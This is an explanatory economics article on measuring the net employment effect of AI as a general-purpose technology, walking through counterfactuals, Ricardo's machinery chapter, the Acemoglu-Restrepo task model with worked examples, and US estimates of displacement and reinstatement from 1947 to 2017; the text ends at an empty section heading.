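# The Net Employment Effect of a General-Purpose Technology: Displacement, Offsetting Gains and the Problem of Telling Them Apart

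## What a net employment effect is and what it is measured against

A general-purpose technology is one that most industries use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples, and many economists now add artificial intelligence (AI). Such a technology takes over some of the work people did, makes some of the remaining work more valuable and creates new kinds of work. Its net employment effect is total employment with the technology minus what total employment would have been at the same date without it. Economists have argued since the early nineteenth century about whether this effect is positive or negative, and nobody has ever been able to observe what employment would have been without the technology.

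A hypothetical firm that sells household goods online starts using an AI system to handle customer enquiries and cuts 100 support staff. Its costs fall, so it lowers its prices, sells more, and hires 60 people in warehousing and purchasing. A rival loses customers and cuts 50 jobs. The AI supplier, which is in another industry, hires 30 people. Households spend their savings elsewhere, and restaurants and shops hire 45 people to serve them. The net employment effect depends on which of these changes are counted. It is a loss of 40 jobs at the firm, 90 in its industry, 60 when the AI supplier is added, and 15 when the restaurants and shops are also included.

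| Boundary | What enters the count | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 100 cut | −100 |
| The adopting firm | and 60 hired in warehousing and purchasing | −40 |
| The industry | and 50 cut at the rival | −90 |
| The country | and 75 hired at the supplier, restaurants and shops | −15 |

If the supplier is foreign, the country's figure becomes −45. The figure also depends on when it is measured. The firm cuts its support staff in the first month, while the restaurants hire only once households have money to spend. If the firm uses its extra profit in the third year to open a repair service with 40 employees, a loss of 15 jobs becomes a gain of 25, even though the AI system is the same.

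The example also depends on the difference between a task and a job. A task is a single piece of work, such as answering a refund request. A job is the bundle of tasks that an employer gives to one person. The AI system took over some tasks, and the managers cut jobs by dividing the remaining tasks among fewer people. They could instead have kept everyone and answered enquiries faster.

The measured employment effect of a technology depends on which jobs are counted and when. *New Technologies and Employment* (Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz, 2025) points out that one AI algorithm can add data scientists in the industry that sells it and remove clerks at the banks that buy it. In Britain, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024), spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s and about 300 by around 1795. Many home spinners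 lost their living, but cheap yarn needed weaving, and handloom weaving drew in thousands of people, including former spinners. A count in 1795 would have shown large losses among spinners and large gains among weavers. Then the power loom spread, and the real wages of handloom weavers more than halved between 1806 and 1820. The date of measurement also matters for AI, since *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation.

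### Gross losses, caused losses and the net effect

Public debate uses "jobs lost to AI" for at least three quantities, which differ by orders of magnitude.

Gross job losses are the easiest to find because governments publish them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026), the official US series, adds up every job lost over a quarter at private workplaces that closed or shrank. Gross job gains are the jobs added at workplaces that opened or grew. In the first quarter of 2026, the Bureau counted 7,293,000 losses and 7,381,000 gains, a net rise of 88,000. Losses on this scale are ordinary. They never fell below 7.2 million in the five quarters to December 2025, including quarters when employment grew.

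Even this count depends on the unit being measured. The bureau compares each workplace's headcount at the start and end of the quarter, so a site that cuts 100 support staff and adds 100 engineers shows no job losses. When the bureau counts by firm instead, total gains and total losses are both lower, because growth at one branch offsets shrinkage at another.

Caused job losses are the part of the gross losses that would not have happened without the technology. The payroll-tax reports behind the official series record headcounts and wages but not the reasons for changes, so this number has to come from another source, such as a survey of workers. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in summer 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Workers rarely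 see why their employer made a cut, though, and to answer accurately they would need to know what the employer would have done without AI. Suppose the invented firm had already planned to move 60 of its 100 support posts abroad. All 100 people might sincerely blame the AI system, but it caused the loss of only 40 jobs.

The net employment effect is the number of jobs that exist because of the technology, wherever they are, minus the number lost because of it. The best-known current estimate for AI comes from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Its economists estimated in April 2026 that AI replacing workers had removed about 25,000 US jobs a month over the previous year, and that AI assisting workers had added back about 9,000 (Fortune, 2026). The difference is a net loss of 16,000 jobs a month, which Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) estimates raised the unemployment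 rate by 0.1 percentage point. By June the monthly net loss was about 11,000, according to *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Goldman economist Elsie Peng says the true effect is probably smaller, since the estimate does not fully capture hiring to build data centres or the extra demand from higher productivity and incomes. In the invented case, that would be like counting the support desk and the warehouse but leaving out most of the restaurants. The estimate offsets some losses with some gains, but it does not cover the whole economy.

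A large gross loss can accompany a small net effect, and the labour economist Guy Berger expects this of AI. His *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026) predicts significant and often painful changes in who does what, with pay cuts and costly moves between jobs, even if total employment hardly moves. A net effect near zero would do little to help the 100 support staff, who are unlikely to be the people the restaurants hire.

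### Jobs created minus jobs lost

The change in employment between two dates equals the jobs created in between minus the jobs lost. This is true by definition, with or without a new technology, so it is a mistake to read the change as the technology's effect.

An example is the model in Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*. It starts with *m* jobs before AI, takes away *K* jobs that disappear because firms fail or because AI replaces workers, and adds *n* new jobs. Employment afterwards is *m* − *K* + *n*, and the model defines the net employment effect as employment after AI minus employment before it, or *n* − *K*. If *n* and *K* contain only jobs that AI created or destroyed, then *n* − *K* is indeed AI's effect. But employment after AI then equals *m* − *K* + *n* only if nothing else has happened in the meantime. In practice the population grows, interest rates move, wars and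 recessions come and go. Written out in full, the change between two dates has two parts:

after − before = (with − without) + (without − before)

The net employment effect of a technology is the difference between employment with the technology and what employment would have been without it. The observed change in employment combines this effect with the change that would have happened anyway. Suppose a region has 1,000,000 jobs before a technology arrives and 1,020,000 five years later, but would have reached 1,035,000 without it. Employment rose by 20,000, but the net effect is a loss of 15,000 jobs. If a slump would instead have cut employment to 990,000 without the technology, the same increase would mean a net gain of 30,000 jobs.

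The second bracket can easily be much larger than the first. Goldman's 16,000 a month comes to 48,000 a quarter, while the quarterly change in US private employment in 2025 ranged from a fall of 321,000 to a rise of 593,000. Nobody could tell from that series alone whether there was an effect of Goldman's size. Berger, too, expects recessions and the business cycle to remain the main influence on unemployment.

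Counts of jobs created and destroyed miss some of AI's effect on employment. If a firm would have hired ten graduates and, because of AI, hires none, it has destroyed no job, but employment is ten lower than it would have been. A struggling firm that survives because AI cut its costs has created no job, but employment is higher by its whole staff. In Dixon's survey, about 6 percent of workers said they had got a job of a kind that did not exist before AI, twice the share who said they had lost a job. The difference of 3 percentage points is not the net effect, because most people who now label data for AI companies would presumably have been doing something else, some of those who lost a job will have found another, and graduates who were never hired had no job to lose.

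### Finding a substitute for the world without the technology

The counterfactual is the world as it would have been at the same date without the technology. No one can observe it, so every estimate of a net effect relies on a substitute. In a drug trial, the substitute is a group of patients who receive a placebo. Economists look for workers, firms or places that the technology has not reached.

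It is hard to find a comparison group for a general-purpose technology because its effects reach most of the economy. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) gave such technologies their standard definition in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995: they are used across many sectors, keep improving, and tend to make invention in the using sectors more productive. If only shoe factories can use a machine, the rest of manufacturing is a possible comparison group. Electricity left no such group, because even a workshop without a motor bought from suppliers that had them and sold to customers whose incomes they had changed. Zeytoon-Nejad notes that most of electricity's benefit arose outside the electricity industry, through higher productivity almost everywhere else. Continuing improvement also makes measurement difficult, since an estimate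 for the AI systems of 2023 concerns a different product from the ones firms use in late 2026.

Researchers therefore compare occupations, firms or places that are more exposed to the technology with those that are less exposed. They give each one a score for how much of its work the technology could do or is already doing. In a 2023 Goldman Sachs analysis that Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz reproduce, the share of US employment exposed to automation by AI ranges from 46 percent in office and administrative support to 1 percent in building and grounds cleaning and maintenance. These scores do not predict job losses. Goldman Sachs notes that customer service representatives and interior designers are both exposed, but designers must visit sites and handle loosely defined work, so AI is more likely to assist them than replace them. Until recently, most exposure indexes did not distinguish between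 assistance and replacement.

The usual method is then difference-in-differences, which uses the scores to compare the change in employment in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed group over the same period. If employment in an exposed occupation falls from 200,000 to 190,000, or 5 percent, while employment in a less exposed one rises by 2 percent, the estimate is minus 7 percentage points, or 14,000 fewer jobs than if the exposed occupation had grown at the same rate as the other. The comparison removes much of the change that would have happened anyway, such as the effect of a recession that hits both groups equally.

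Comparing a more exposed occupation with a less exposed one isolates the technology's effect only if employment in the two was following the same trend beforehand and the technology did not affect the less exposed one. A general-purpose technology will almost certainly violate the second condition. If AI makes households richer and they spend more on everything, employment rises in both occupations, and subtracting one change from the other removes that shared gain along with the effect of any recession that hit both. Economists call the part that cancels the common effect, and it is still part of the net employment effect.

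### The old dispute about machines

The early nineteenth-century economists had no such data and reasoned from how markets work. They held that machines make up for the jobs they remove, a view Karl Marx later named the compensation theory. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz list the channels: work in building the machines, lower prices that raise sales, profits that pay for new investment, and lower wages that make hiring attractive again. David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the day, also denied that machines reduced the need for workers, in an 1819 speech to Parliament that Acemoglu and Johnson quote.

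Two years later, Ricardo changed his mind and added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* to explain his mistake. He had assumed that whatever raises the income of landlords and capitalists also raises the total product that supports the workers. His counterexample is a capitalist with £20,000 who spends £13,000 of it on wages each year. One year, half the men build a machine instead of producing food and other necessaries. The capitalist's profit stays at £2,000, but total product falls from £15,000 to £7,500. That leaves only £5,500 to pay workers the next year, so the demand for labour falls by more than half.

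Ricardo thought machines could reduce employment but did not always do so. Cheaper goods would let the owners save more, those savings would fund jobs for some of the displaced workers, and a large enough rise in output could create work for all of them. He also opposed discouraging machinery because he thought capital would then go abroad and fund no jobs at home. This argument uses a different counterfactual. The £20,000 example compares a country with the machine to the same country without it, whereas the argument about capital compares a country with the machine to one that refuses it while its neighbours adopt it. Machinery can look harmful in the first comparison and beneficial in the second. People arguing about AI and jobs switch between the two comparisons in the same way.

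It is uncertain why Ricardo changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the cause was probably the distress of the handloom weavers, which he would have encountered as a new member of Parliament. Their reason is that he had already rejected a similar argument in a private letter in 1817.

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes gave the worry its modern name, technological unemployment, and defined it as unemployment caused by savings of labour "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". He called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and expected living standards in the advanced countries to be four to eight times higher within a century. He also imagined people sharing the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week, which would not appear as a loss in a count of people in jobs.

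Keynes did not say how long the temporary phase would last. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, new kinds of work became widespread in Britain after about 1850. A weaver who was twenty in 1815, when power looms were spreading, would have been fifty-five by 1850.

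## How automation lowers and raises the demand for labour

The compensation theorists could list ways that machines create work to replace what they displace, and Ricardo could construct a case where they created too little, but neither side could weigh the losses against the gains. Much recent research does this with a model of individual tasks. The best-known version is in *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), and a draft with the same title (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) contains the general formulas. In this model, a technology can affect the demand for labour only by changing how much the economy produces or by changing workers' share of the income from it.

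### Who does which task

Making a shirt involves design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, transport and sales. People can do all of these tasks, and capital (machines and software) can do some. Acemoglu and Restrepo order the tasks by how good people are at them compared with machines, so machines have the advantage at the low end and people at the high end.

Two points on the line describe the state of technology. Machines can do every task up to *I*, the automation threshold, and only people can do the tasks beyond it. *N* is the newest task, at the top of the line. The line always runs from *N* − 1 to *N*, so a new task at the top pushes the oldest one off the bottom. In the basic version, machines are cheaper than people at every task they can do, so capital does the tasks from *N* − 1 to *I* and labour does those from *I* to *N*. Automation raises *I*, and the invention of new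 tasks raises *N*.

The link to labour demand is an accounting identity:

wage bill = value added × labour share

Value added is the value of what firms produce minus what they spend on materials and other purchased inputs. If value added is 100 and workers receive 60, the labour share is 60 percent. The model explains only the wage bill, not how a change in it divides between pay and the number of jobs.

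The labour share also depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, which measures how far spending shifts towards a task when it becomes cheaper. In the simplest case σ equals 1, and each task takes a fixed share of spending whatever its price. The labour share then equals *N* − *I*, the share of tasks that people do. When σ is above or below 1, the labour share depends on wages and the price of capital too, but automation still lowers it and new tasks still raise it.

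### The effect of moving the threshold

When *I* rises, machines take over tasks that people did, and workers crowd into the tasks that remain. Their share of value added falls, which is the displacement effect. Firms adopt the machines because they are cheaper, so the economy produces more with the same resources and demand rises for the tasks that people still do. That is the productivity effect. Measured in logarithms, in which small changes are close to percentage changes, the two simply add up:

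change in wage bill = productivity effect + displacement effect

With σ equal to 1, each has a simple formula. The productivity effect is the share of tasks that machines take over, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. The saving on a single task is

log (wage ÷ worker's output) − log (rental rate ÷ machine's output)

where the rental rate is the price of using a unit of capital for a given time. The displacement effect is the logarithm of the new labour share divided by the old one.

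Suppose that workers do 60 percent of tasks and machines take over 5 of those 60 points. The automated tasks become cheaper by an average of 0.30 in logs, or about 26 percent, at the wage and rental rate in force when each is automated. The productivity effect is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, which raises the wage bill by about 1.5 percent. The displacement effect is log (55 ÷ 60) = −0.087, which lowers it by about 8.3 percent. Together, they reduce the wage bill by about 7 percent. If value added was 100 before, it is now 101.5, and workers receive 55.8 instead of 60.

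That calculation holds total capital fixed. The existing machines have to cover 45 percent of tasks instead of 40, so they become scarce and their rental rate rises by about 14 percent. Capital owners collect more than the whole gain in output.

Suppose instead that firms can get as much capital as they want at the old rental rate, and that the saving on each task is still 0.30 when a machine takes it over. Competition keeps the price of output in line with its cost, and the owners of machines earn no more per machine than before, so the whole saving goes to workers. Each small step of automation raises the wage by the cost saving divided by the labour share at that point. Over the move from 60 to 55 percent, this raises wages by 0.30 × 0.087 = 0.026, or about 2.6 percent, even though the labour share has fallen just as far.

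| | Before | After, capital fixed | After, capital expands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added | 100 | 101.5 | 112.0 |
| Labour share | 60% | 55% | 55% |
| Wage bill | 60 | 55.8 | 61.6 |
| Income of capital owners | 40 | 45.7 | 50.4 |

The sign changes because output grows much more when capital expands. Displacement reduces the wage bill by 8.7 percent in both columns. Output grows by 1.5 percent with fixed capital and by 12 percent with expanding capital, which is enough to outweigh the displacement. Nearly all of the 12 percent comes from firms installing 26 percent more machines.

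The result agrees with the 2018 draft, in which Acemoglu and Restrepo note that automation is likely to draw in more capital, which can raise labour demand, but that the labour share falls regardless. In *Modeling Automation* (2018), they also find that automation can lower the wage for realistic parameter values, and they treat the build-up of capital as part of the long-run adjustment. The assumption of fixed capital better fits the first months after a technology arrives, while expanding capital better fits the later years, provided that savers or foreign investors will supply the extra capital without demanding a higher return. The same technology could therefore lower the wage bill at first and raise it later.

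### Why a mediocre machine can do more harm than a brilliant one

In the task model, a machine that is barely worth buying threatens labour demand more than one that does a job far better than any person could. If both take over the same tasks, they displace the same workers, but the better machine cuts costs more and so has a larger productivity effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies that displace workers while saving little "so-so technologies".

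The same 5-point shift from labour to capital gives very different results depending on how much the machine saves.

| Machine's cost as a share of the worker's | Saving in logs | Wage bill, capital fixed | Wage bill, capital expands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | −8.1% | +0.4% |
| 74% | 0.30 | −6.9% | +2.6% |
| 8% | 2.50 | +3.9% | +24.3% |

With capital fixed, the wage bill falls unless the machine does the work for less than about 18 percent of the worker's cost. With capital free to expand, even the worst machine in the table raises wages slightly, because no firm installs a machine that costs more than the worker it replaces. So-so technologies therefore harm workers while capital is scarce. They can also do lasting harm to particular groups, which the example misses because it treats all workers as interchangeable. A real support worker may not be able to do the tasks that remain.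 *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023), a review, weighs the gain from lower costs against the opportunities lost by workers whose tasks machines have taken over.

The 2019 paper's example of a so-so technology is automated customer service, which had replaced human staff but which people generally considered poor in quality. Acemoglu and Restrepo add that several uses of AI in 2019, in tasks that were difficult for machines, might also be so-so technologies. At the invented household goods firm, an AI system that cost 95 percent as much as the staff would have removed the same 100 jobs, but the savings would have paid for hardly any of the 60 new ones.

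The saving from automation also depends on the wage of the workers it replaces. Suppose an AI system can deal with an enquiry for $4. The saving is 1.10 in logs in a country where a support worker costs $12 per enquiry, and 0.22 where the worker costs $5. If 5 percentage points of tasks are automated in both countries and capital is fixed, the wage bill falls by about 3 percent in the high-wage country and about 7 percent in the low-wage one. Automation therefore raises productivity more where labour is scarce and expensive than where it is cheap.

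Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that this could explain why automation appears to have had better effects on labour demand in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where production workers are ageing and scarce, than in the United States. They also connect it to the historian H. J. Habakkuk's argument that nineteenth-century America outgrew Britain because it was short of labour. In his account, high wages encouraged firms to mechanise, which raised productivity a good deal, and wages then rose again. Both interpretations fit the model, but Acemoglu and Restrepo do not test either against rival explanations.

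### New tasks and better tools

If automation were the only kind of technical change, *I* would keep moving towards *N*, leaving people with almost nothing to do, and labour's share of income would shrink steadily towards zero. Acemoglu and Restrepo explain that this has not happened because *N* has been moving as well. Nineteenth-century industry mechanised spinning and weaving but also created work for machinists, repairmen, conductors and managers. Computers took over clerical tasks but also created work in software development, database design and computer security.

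A rise in *N* has two effects on the wage bill:

change in wage bill = productivity effect + reinstatement effect

The reinstatement effect is the reverse of displacement, because people take on a wider range of tasks and their share of value added rises. The productivity effect is again positive, as firms adopt a new task only if people can do it more cheaply than machines did the old task it replaces. Since both effects are positive, new tasks always raise labour demand in the model.

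Suppose 5 points of new tasks follow the 5 points of automation in the earlier example, with capital fixed and the same saving of 0.30. The labour share returns from 55 to 60 percent. Reinstatement adds 8.7 percent in logs, which exactly cancels the displacement, but the two productivity effects of 1.5 percent each remain, so the wage bill ends about 3 percent higher than it started. Even when automation is rapid, labour demand grows with productivity as long as new tasks keep pace.

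It is harder to say whether new tasks will keep pace with automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, model an economy in which firms choose between inventing ways to automate tasks and inventing new tasks for people. Automation lowers the cost of producing with labour, which makes further automation less profitable and inventing new tasks more profitable, so the two tend back towards balance. The mechanism resembles the compensation theorists' argument about lower wages, except that it works through inventors as well as employers. The adjustment could take a long time, and workers' pay would be lower in the meantime.

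Some technologies move neither *I* nor *N*. A better search tool for customer records makes a support worker faster at a job that the worker keeps. Economists call this labour-augmenting technology, and its effect is

change in wage bill = productivity effect + substitution effect

The productivity effect of a 1 percent improvement in all of labour's tasks equals the labour share, so with a share of 60 percent it adds 0.6 percent to the wage bill. The substitution effect occurs because labour's tasks become cheaper relative to machines' tasks. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, buyers' use of the cheaper tasks rises proportionally less than their price falls, so a larger share of spending goes to the tasks that machines do. The substitution effect equals (σ − 1)/σ × (1 − labour share). Acemoglu and Restrepo use a σ of 0.8, following estimates for whole industries,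 which gives −0.25 × 0.4 = −0.1. Together, the two effects raise the wage bill by 0.5 percent.

Better tools would reduce the wage bill only if σ were below 1 minus the labour share, which is 0.4 here. Estimates of σ for single firms range from 0.4 to 0.7, and estimates for industries are higher because customers can switch between firms. A tool that helps workers with tasks they still do will therefore almost always raise labour demand, while a machine that takes over tasks may raise or lower it.

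Machines can also improve at tasks they already do, which displaces nobody. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the deepening of automation. In the simplest case, if machines do 45 percent of tasks and become 10 percent more productive at all of them, the wage bill rises by about 4.5 percent. The difference between deepening and automating new tasks matters for AI because its systems change every few months. When a company replaces one AI support system with a cheaper one that handles the same enquiries, labour demand goes up. If the new system also handles complaints that staff used to deal with, *I* has moved, and the displacement offsets at least part of the gain from the saving.

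### When activity moves between industries

So far we have treated the economy as one industry. When there are many, automation in one of them changes prices and incomes, which shifts spending between industries. Because industries pay different shares of their value added to workers, this shift changes the total wage bill even if no task moves between workers and machines. This is called the composition effect. Suppose workers receive 60 percent of value added on average, and 1 percent of value added moves from an industry that pays them 40 percent to one that pays them 70 percent. Wages then rise by 0.3 percent of value added, which is half a percent of the wage bill. The opposite shift would lower the wage bill by the same amount.

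The mechanisation of American farming between 1850 and 1910 is the standard example. Horse-drawn reapers and harvesters took over work that people had done by hand, and the labour share in agriculture fell from 33 to 17 percent. Agriculture was then about a third of the US economy, so the displacement was very large. Yet total labour demand increased, for two reasons according to Acemoglu and Restrepo. Production and employment moved from farms to industry, which paid workers a much larger share of its value added. The labour share within industry also rose, from 47 to 55 percent, as factories created new kinds of jobs, some of them making farm equipment.

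This rough calculation treats everything outside farming as industry. Agriculture was a third of the economy, and its labour share fell by 16 points, which lowered the national share by 5.3 points. Industry was the other two thirds, and its labour share rose by 8 points, which raised the national share by the same amount. Reinstatement in the factories therefore offset displacement on the farms, and the national labour share stayed at about 42 percent. If farming had then shrunk from a third of the economy to a fifth, the composition effect alone would have raised the national share to about 47 percent.

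A fuller calculation in the 2018 draft weights each sector by its wage bill. There Acemoglu and Restrepo find that displacement slightly outweighed reinstatement over the whole period, and that the composition effect was larger than in later periods. (In the United States since 1987 the shift from manufacturing to services has had little such effect, because the two pay out similar shares to workers.)

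The evidence for the farm case is indirect. Nobody counted the tasks that moved between workers and machines on farms or in factories, so the effects are estimated from changes in labour shares. The draft assumes that σ equals 1 because nineteenth-century data on wages and the price of capital in each sector are missing. If σ was not 1, some of the fall in agriculture's labour share may reflect a change in the price of labour relative to capital rather than a shift of tasks from workers to machines.

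### Assumptions and objections

The basic formulas assume that firms adopt every machine and every new task as soon as it is profitable, but real firms take longer. Automatic telephone switching, for instance, was at first profitable only in larger markets, and it spread as the technology improved and service areas grew. Slow adoption delays both the displacement and the saving, so it changes when they occur more than how they arise. Acemoglu and Restrepo also acknowledge that if wages or the price of capital change greatly, firms may no longer find it worthwhile to automate every task that machines can do. The division of tasks would then depend on prices as well as on *I* and *N*.

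A deeper objection is to the assumption that tasks are separate, so that a machine can take over one without affecting how anyone does the others. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study production in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so that one badly done task spoils the whole product. The name comes from the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among tasks, so when a machine takes one over, the worker can concentrate on the rest.

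For example, a worker might divide a day equally between two tasks, with the quality of each equal to the fraction of the day spent on it. The product's value is the two qualities multiplied together, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine takes over one task at quality 0.5, the same quality the worker achieved, the worker can spend the whole day on the other, which doubles the product's value to 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If a second machine of quality 0.5 then took over the other task, the value would fall back to 0.25, so automating the first task has made automating the second less worthwhile.

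Gans and Goldfarb show that in such cases labour income can rise under partial automation, because the tasks that people keep become worth more. They conclude that exposure scores which add up the risk to each task separately will overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another. This is a criticism of how economists apply the task model more than of its basic logic. The extra value in the example is a productivity effect, but a much larger one than the machine's own cost saving would suggest. The gain also depends on people keeping a task that limits the quality of the whole, and it would end if a machine became good enough to take over that last task.

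AI systems that carry out several steps in a row also complicate the task model, which assigns work by comparative advantage, so that people keep the tasks at which they are relatively best. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, in which a firm can hand a run of neighbouring steps to an AI system as a single chain. It shows that comparative advantage can then fail to predict who does what. For example, if a report must be researched, checked and formatted, a firm might leave the checking to the AI even though a person would do it somewhat better, because bringing a person in halfway means two extra handovers. With chaining, there may be no single threshold *I* that separates machine tasks from human ones.

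The model has to distinguish automating a task from assisting a worker, because a better tool almost always raises the wage bill, while a machine that replaces labour may reduce it. The most important objection for AI is that this distinction often depends on how finely one divides the work. If an AI system drafts replies to refund requests and a person corrects and sends them, the system has automated the task of drafting and assisted with the task of replying.

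Studies of how people use AI disagree on what counts as automation. Two of them use records of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, sorted by how the user works with the AI. Some conversations are "directive", meaning the user hands over the whole task, while others are "feedback loops", in which the user and the AI go back and forth until the result is right. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* counts feedback loops as automation. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) counts them as augmentation, the usual word for assisting workers, and finds that 78.7 percent of interactions are augmentation and 21.3 percent automation. Feedback loops make up 32.5 percent of all interactions, so counting them as automation would change the split to 46.2 percent augmentation and 53.8 percent automation.

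*The AI Skills Shift* presents its figure as a challenge to the idea of AI as a "job killer", but the majority behind that conclusion depends on how one category is classified. A task's label can also hide a mix of automation and augmentation. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* counts preparing and grading tests as an automated task because 62 percent of the conversations about it fall under automation, although 36 percent fall under augmentation.

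Some researchers prefer a scale to a two-way split between automation and augmentation. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) rates tasks on five levels of human involvement, starting from one at which the AI handles the task alone. It still divides the levels into two groups, treating the lowest two as suited to automation and the other three as suited to augmentation.

Some economists doubt that the distinction between automation and augmentation should guide choices about technology. A widely read essay from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2022) sets the two against each other and traces the ambition to automate all human labour to the early days of AI research. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply in *The Turing Transformation* that automating one task can often augment people in their other tasks and in their jobs as a whole. In their view, who gains and who loses depends more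 on whose tasks machines take over than on whether automation happens. This is consistent with the task model, in which the productivity effect raises demand for the tasks that people keep. But their argument does mean that labelling an AI tool as automation or augmentation is a poor guide to whether it raises or lowers the wage bill.

The model provides a test based on labour's share of an industry's value added. That share falls if an AI system has taken over part of the work, because some of the payment for that work now goes to the system's owner, but it should hardly change if the system has only made workers better at what they do. The test works for an industry over several years, and much less well for a single tool or firm. Labour's share also changes with wages and the price of capital, so researchers must first estimate how much of the change those prices explain.

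## How much displacement and new work past technology brought

Acemoglu and Restrepo ran this labour-share test on the US private sector for 1947 to 2017. No statistical office records which tasks pass from people to machines, so they inferred this from national accounts data on each industry's output, payroll, and labour and capital costs.

### Estimating displacement from the labour share

The calculation begins with the percentage change in an industry's labour share. Part of that change may have nothing to do with who does which task. When wages rise faster than the price of capital and σ is below 1, the tasks that people do take a larger share of spending simply because they have become dearer. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate this part, the substitution effect, as

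(1 − σ) × (1 − labour share) × (wage growth − growth of the rental rate − *g*)

where *g* is the rate at which technology makes labour more productive relative to capital in the tasks each already does. They set σ at 0.8 and *g* at the growth rate of labour productivity, which was 2 percent a year up to 1987 and 1.46 percent afterwards. They attribute whatever the substitution effect leaves unexplained to a change in task content, meaning a shift of tasks between people and machines.

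Suppose an industry's labour share falls from 60 to 57 percent over five years, a fall of 5.1 percent in logs. Over the same period, wages rise by 20 percent, the rental rate stays flat, and *g* totals 10 percent. The substitution effect is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.8 percent, so prices alone would have raised the labour share slightly. The change in task content is therefore −5.9 percent, or about −1.2 percent a year.

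Acemoglu and Restrepo average these changes over five years and weight each industry by its share of the national wage bill. They define displacement as the sum of the changes in industries where task content moved against labour, and reinstatement as the sum in industries where it moved towards labour. They measure the wage bill per person to keep population growth out of the results.

| Percent per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
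|---|---|---|
| Growth of the wage bill per head | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Productivity effect (growth of output per head) | 2.4 | 1.54 |
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Net change in task content | −0.01 | −0.35 |
| Composition and substitution effects (the remainder) | about +0.1 | about +0.1 |

In the four decades after the Second World War, displacement and reinstatement almost cancelled out, and the wage bill grew about as fast as output. After 1987, displacement sped up and reinstatement slowed. The difference reduced labour demand by 0.35 percent a year, or about 10 percent by 2017. In manufacturing, displacement was 1.1 percent a year, or about 30 percent over the period.

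Wage-bill growth fell by about 1.2 points a year between the two periods, and slower growth in output per head accounts for nearly three quarters of that, more than the change in task content does. Acemoglu and Restrepo suspect that the two causes are connected. New tasks raise productivity, so creating fewer of them slows growth, and much of the recent automation may have been "so-so", replacing workers without raising productivity much. They also suggest that the US tax code has encouraged firms to automate too much by subsidising equipment and taxing employment. They propose these ideas for further research and do not test them.

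The drag of 0.35 percent a year excludes the output gains from automation, so it is not automation's net effect on labour demand. The table includes those gains in the productivity row, along with growth from better schooling, more women in paid work and other sources. It breaks down the change in the wage bill but does not estimate what the wage bill would have been without computers and robots.

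### What else ends up in the residual

Separating displacement from reinstatement requires assuming that an industry does not automate and create new tasks in the same five-year period. Suppose automation lowers an industry's labour share by 3 percent while new tasks raise it by 2 percent. The method records displacement of 1 percent and no reinstatement, although the net figure of −1 percent is unaffected. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore describe both estimates as lower bounds. The data cover only 61 industries after 1987, some of them very large, so such overlap must be common.

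Errors in the data have the opposite effect, inflating the estimates of both displacement and reinstatement. If an industry's true labour share is constant but the measured share fluctuates, the falls count as displacement and the rises as reinstatement. Acemoglu and Restrepo average over five years for this reason, and both estimates are larger when they use yearly changes instead. The two figures are lower bounds only if the averaging has removed most of the noise.

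Market power is a more serious problem, because it can distort the net figure too. For example, suppose an industry has value added of 100 and a wage bill of 60. If two of its firms merge and raise their prices, value added might rise to 105 while workers do the same work for the same pay. The labour share would fall from 60 to 57.1 percent, and the method would count most of the fall as displacement, although no machine had taken over any work. The effect would be similar if employers gained more power to hold down wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge both possibilities and leave them for later work.

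Imports of finished goods reduce an industry's sales. This counts as part of the productivity and composition effects, and Acemoglu and Restrepo find no link between Chinese imports and task content. Offshoring, in which a firm buys from abroad the parts its own workers used to make, does shift task content against labour. It affected different industries from automation, so it does not explain the link between automation and task content, but the total of 0.70 percent a year includes its effect.

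To check whether the residual is related to technology, Acemoglu and Restrepo compare it with direct measures across industries. Task content moved against labour in industries that installed more robots or had more routine jobs in 1990, and towards labour in industries whose occupations contained more new job titles. Each measure alone explains only 8 to 18 percent of the differences between industries. The link with routine jobs also weakens, and is no longer statistically significant, once they allow for manufacturing having done worse than other sectors.

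Their best argument for a real shift in tasks is that, if technology had only made labour and capital better at their existing tasks, the observed changes in labour shares would have required productivity gains several times larger than those the United States achieved. This rules out one rival explanation, but it doesn't rule out market power as a cause of the changes.

### Counting new job titles

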